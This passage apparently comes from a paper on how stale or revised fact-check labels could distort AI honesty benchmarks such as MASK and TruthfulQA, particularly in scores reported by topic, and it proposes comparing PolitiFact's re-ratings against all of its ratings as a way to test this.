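One could reply that revisions cluster on contested topics, and that honesty tests favour those topics. The evidence for such clustering is limited. On X, notes about politics and health disappear more often than other notes, but volunteers' votes decide which notes disappear, and newsroom editors may behave differently. The famous political re-ratings are weak evidence because critics went looking for them, and many retractions have little to do with a paper's topic. Evans and colleagues argue that controversial claims are the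 most exposed to political capture, but they offer no counts. Comparing the subjects of PolitiFact's re-ratings with those of all its ratings would provide better evidence.

MASK deliberately leaves out debated questions, so the second part of the reply is wrong about it. TruthfulQA does cover politics, health and conspiracy theories, but its questions concern misconceptions that reliable public sources can usually settle. Many truth probes are trained on simple statements about geography or science. A test built from LIAR or another collection of political fact-checks would be much more exposed to stale labels, because its claims are often contested.

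Clustering could still matter when researchers report honesty or truthfulness by topic. TruthfulQA has about 21 questions per category on average, so one stale label can change a category's score by almost five percentage points. Two or three stale labels about the origin of the coronavirus would hardly affect the overall score, but they could make a model that had kept up with the evidence look unreliable on that subject.
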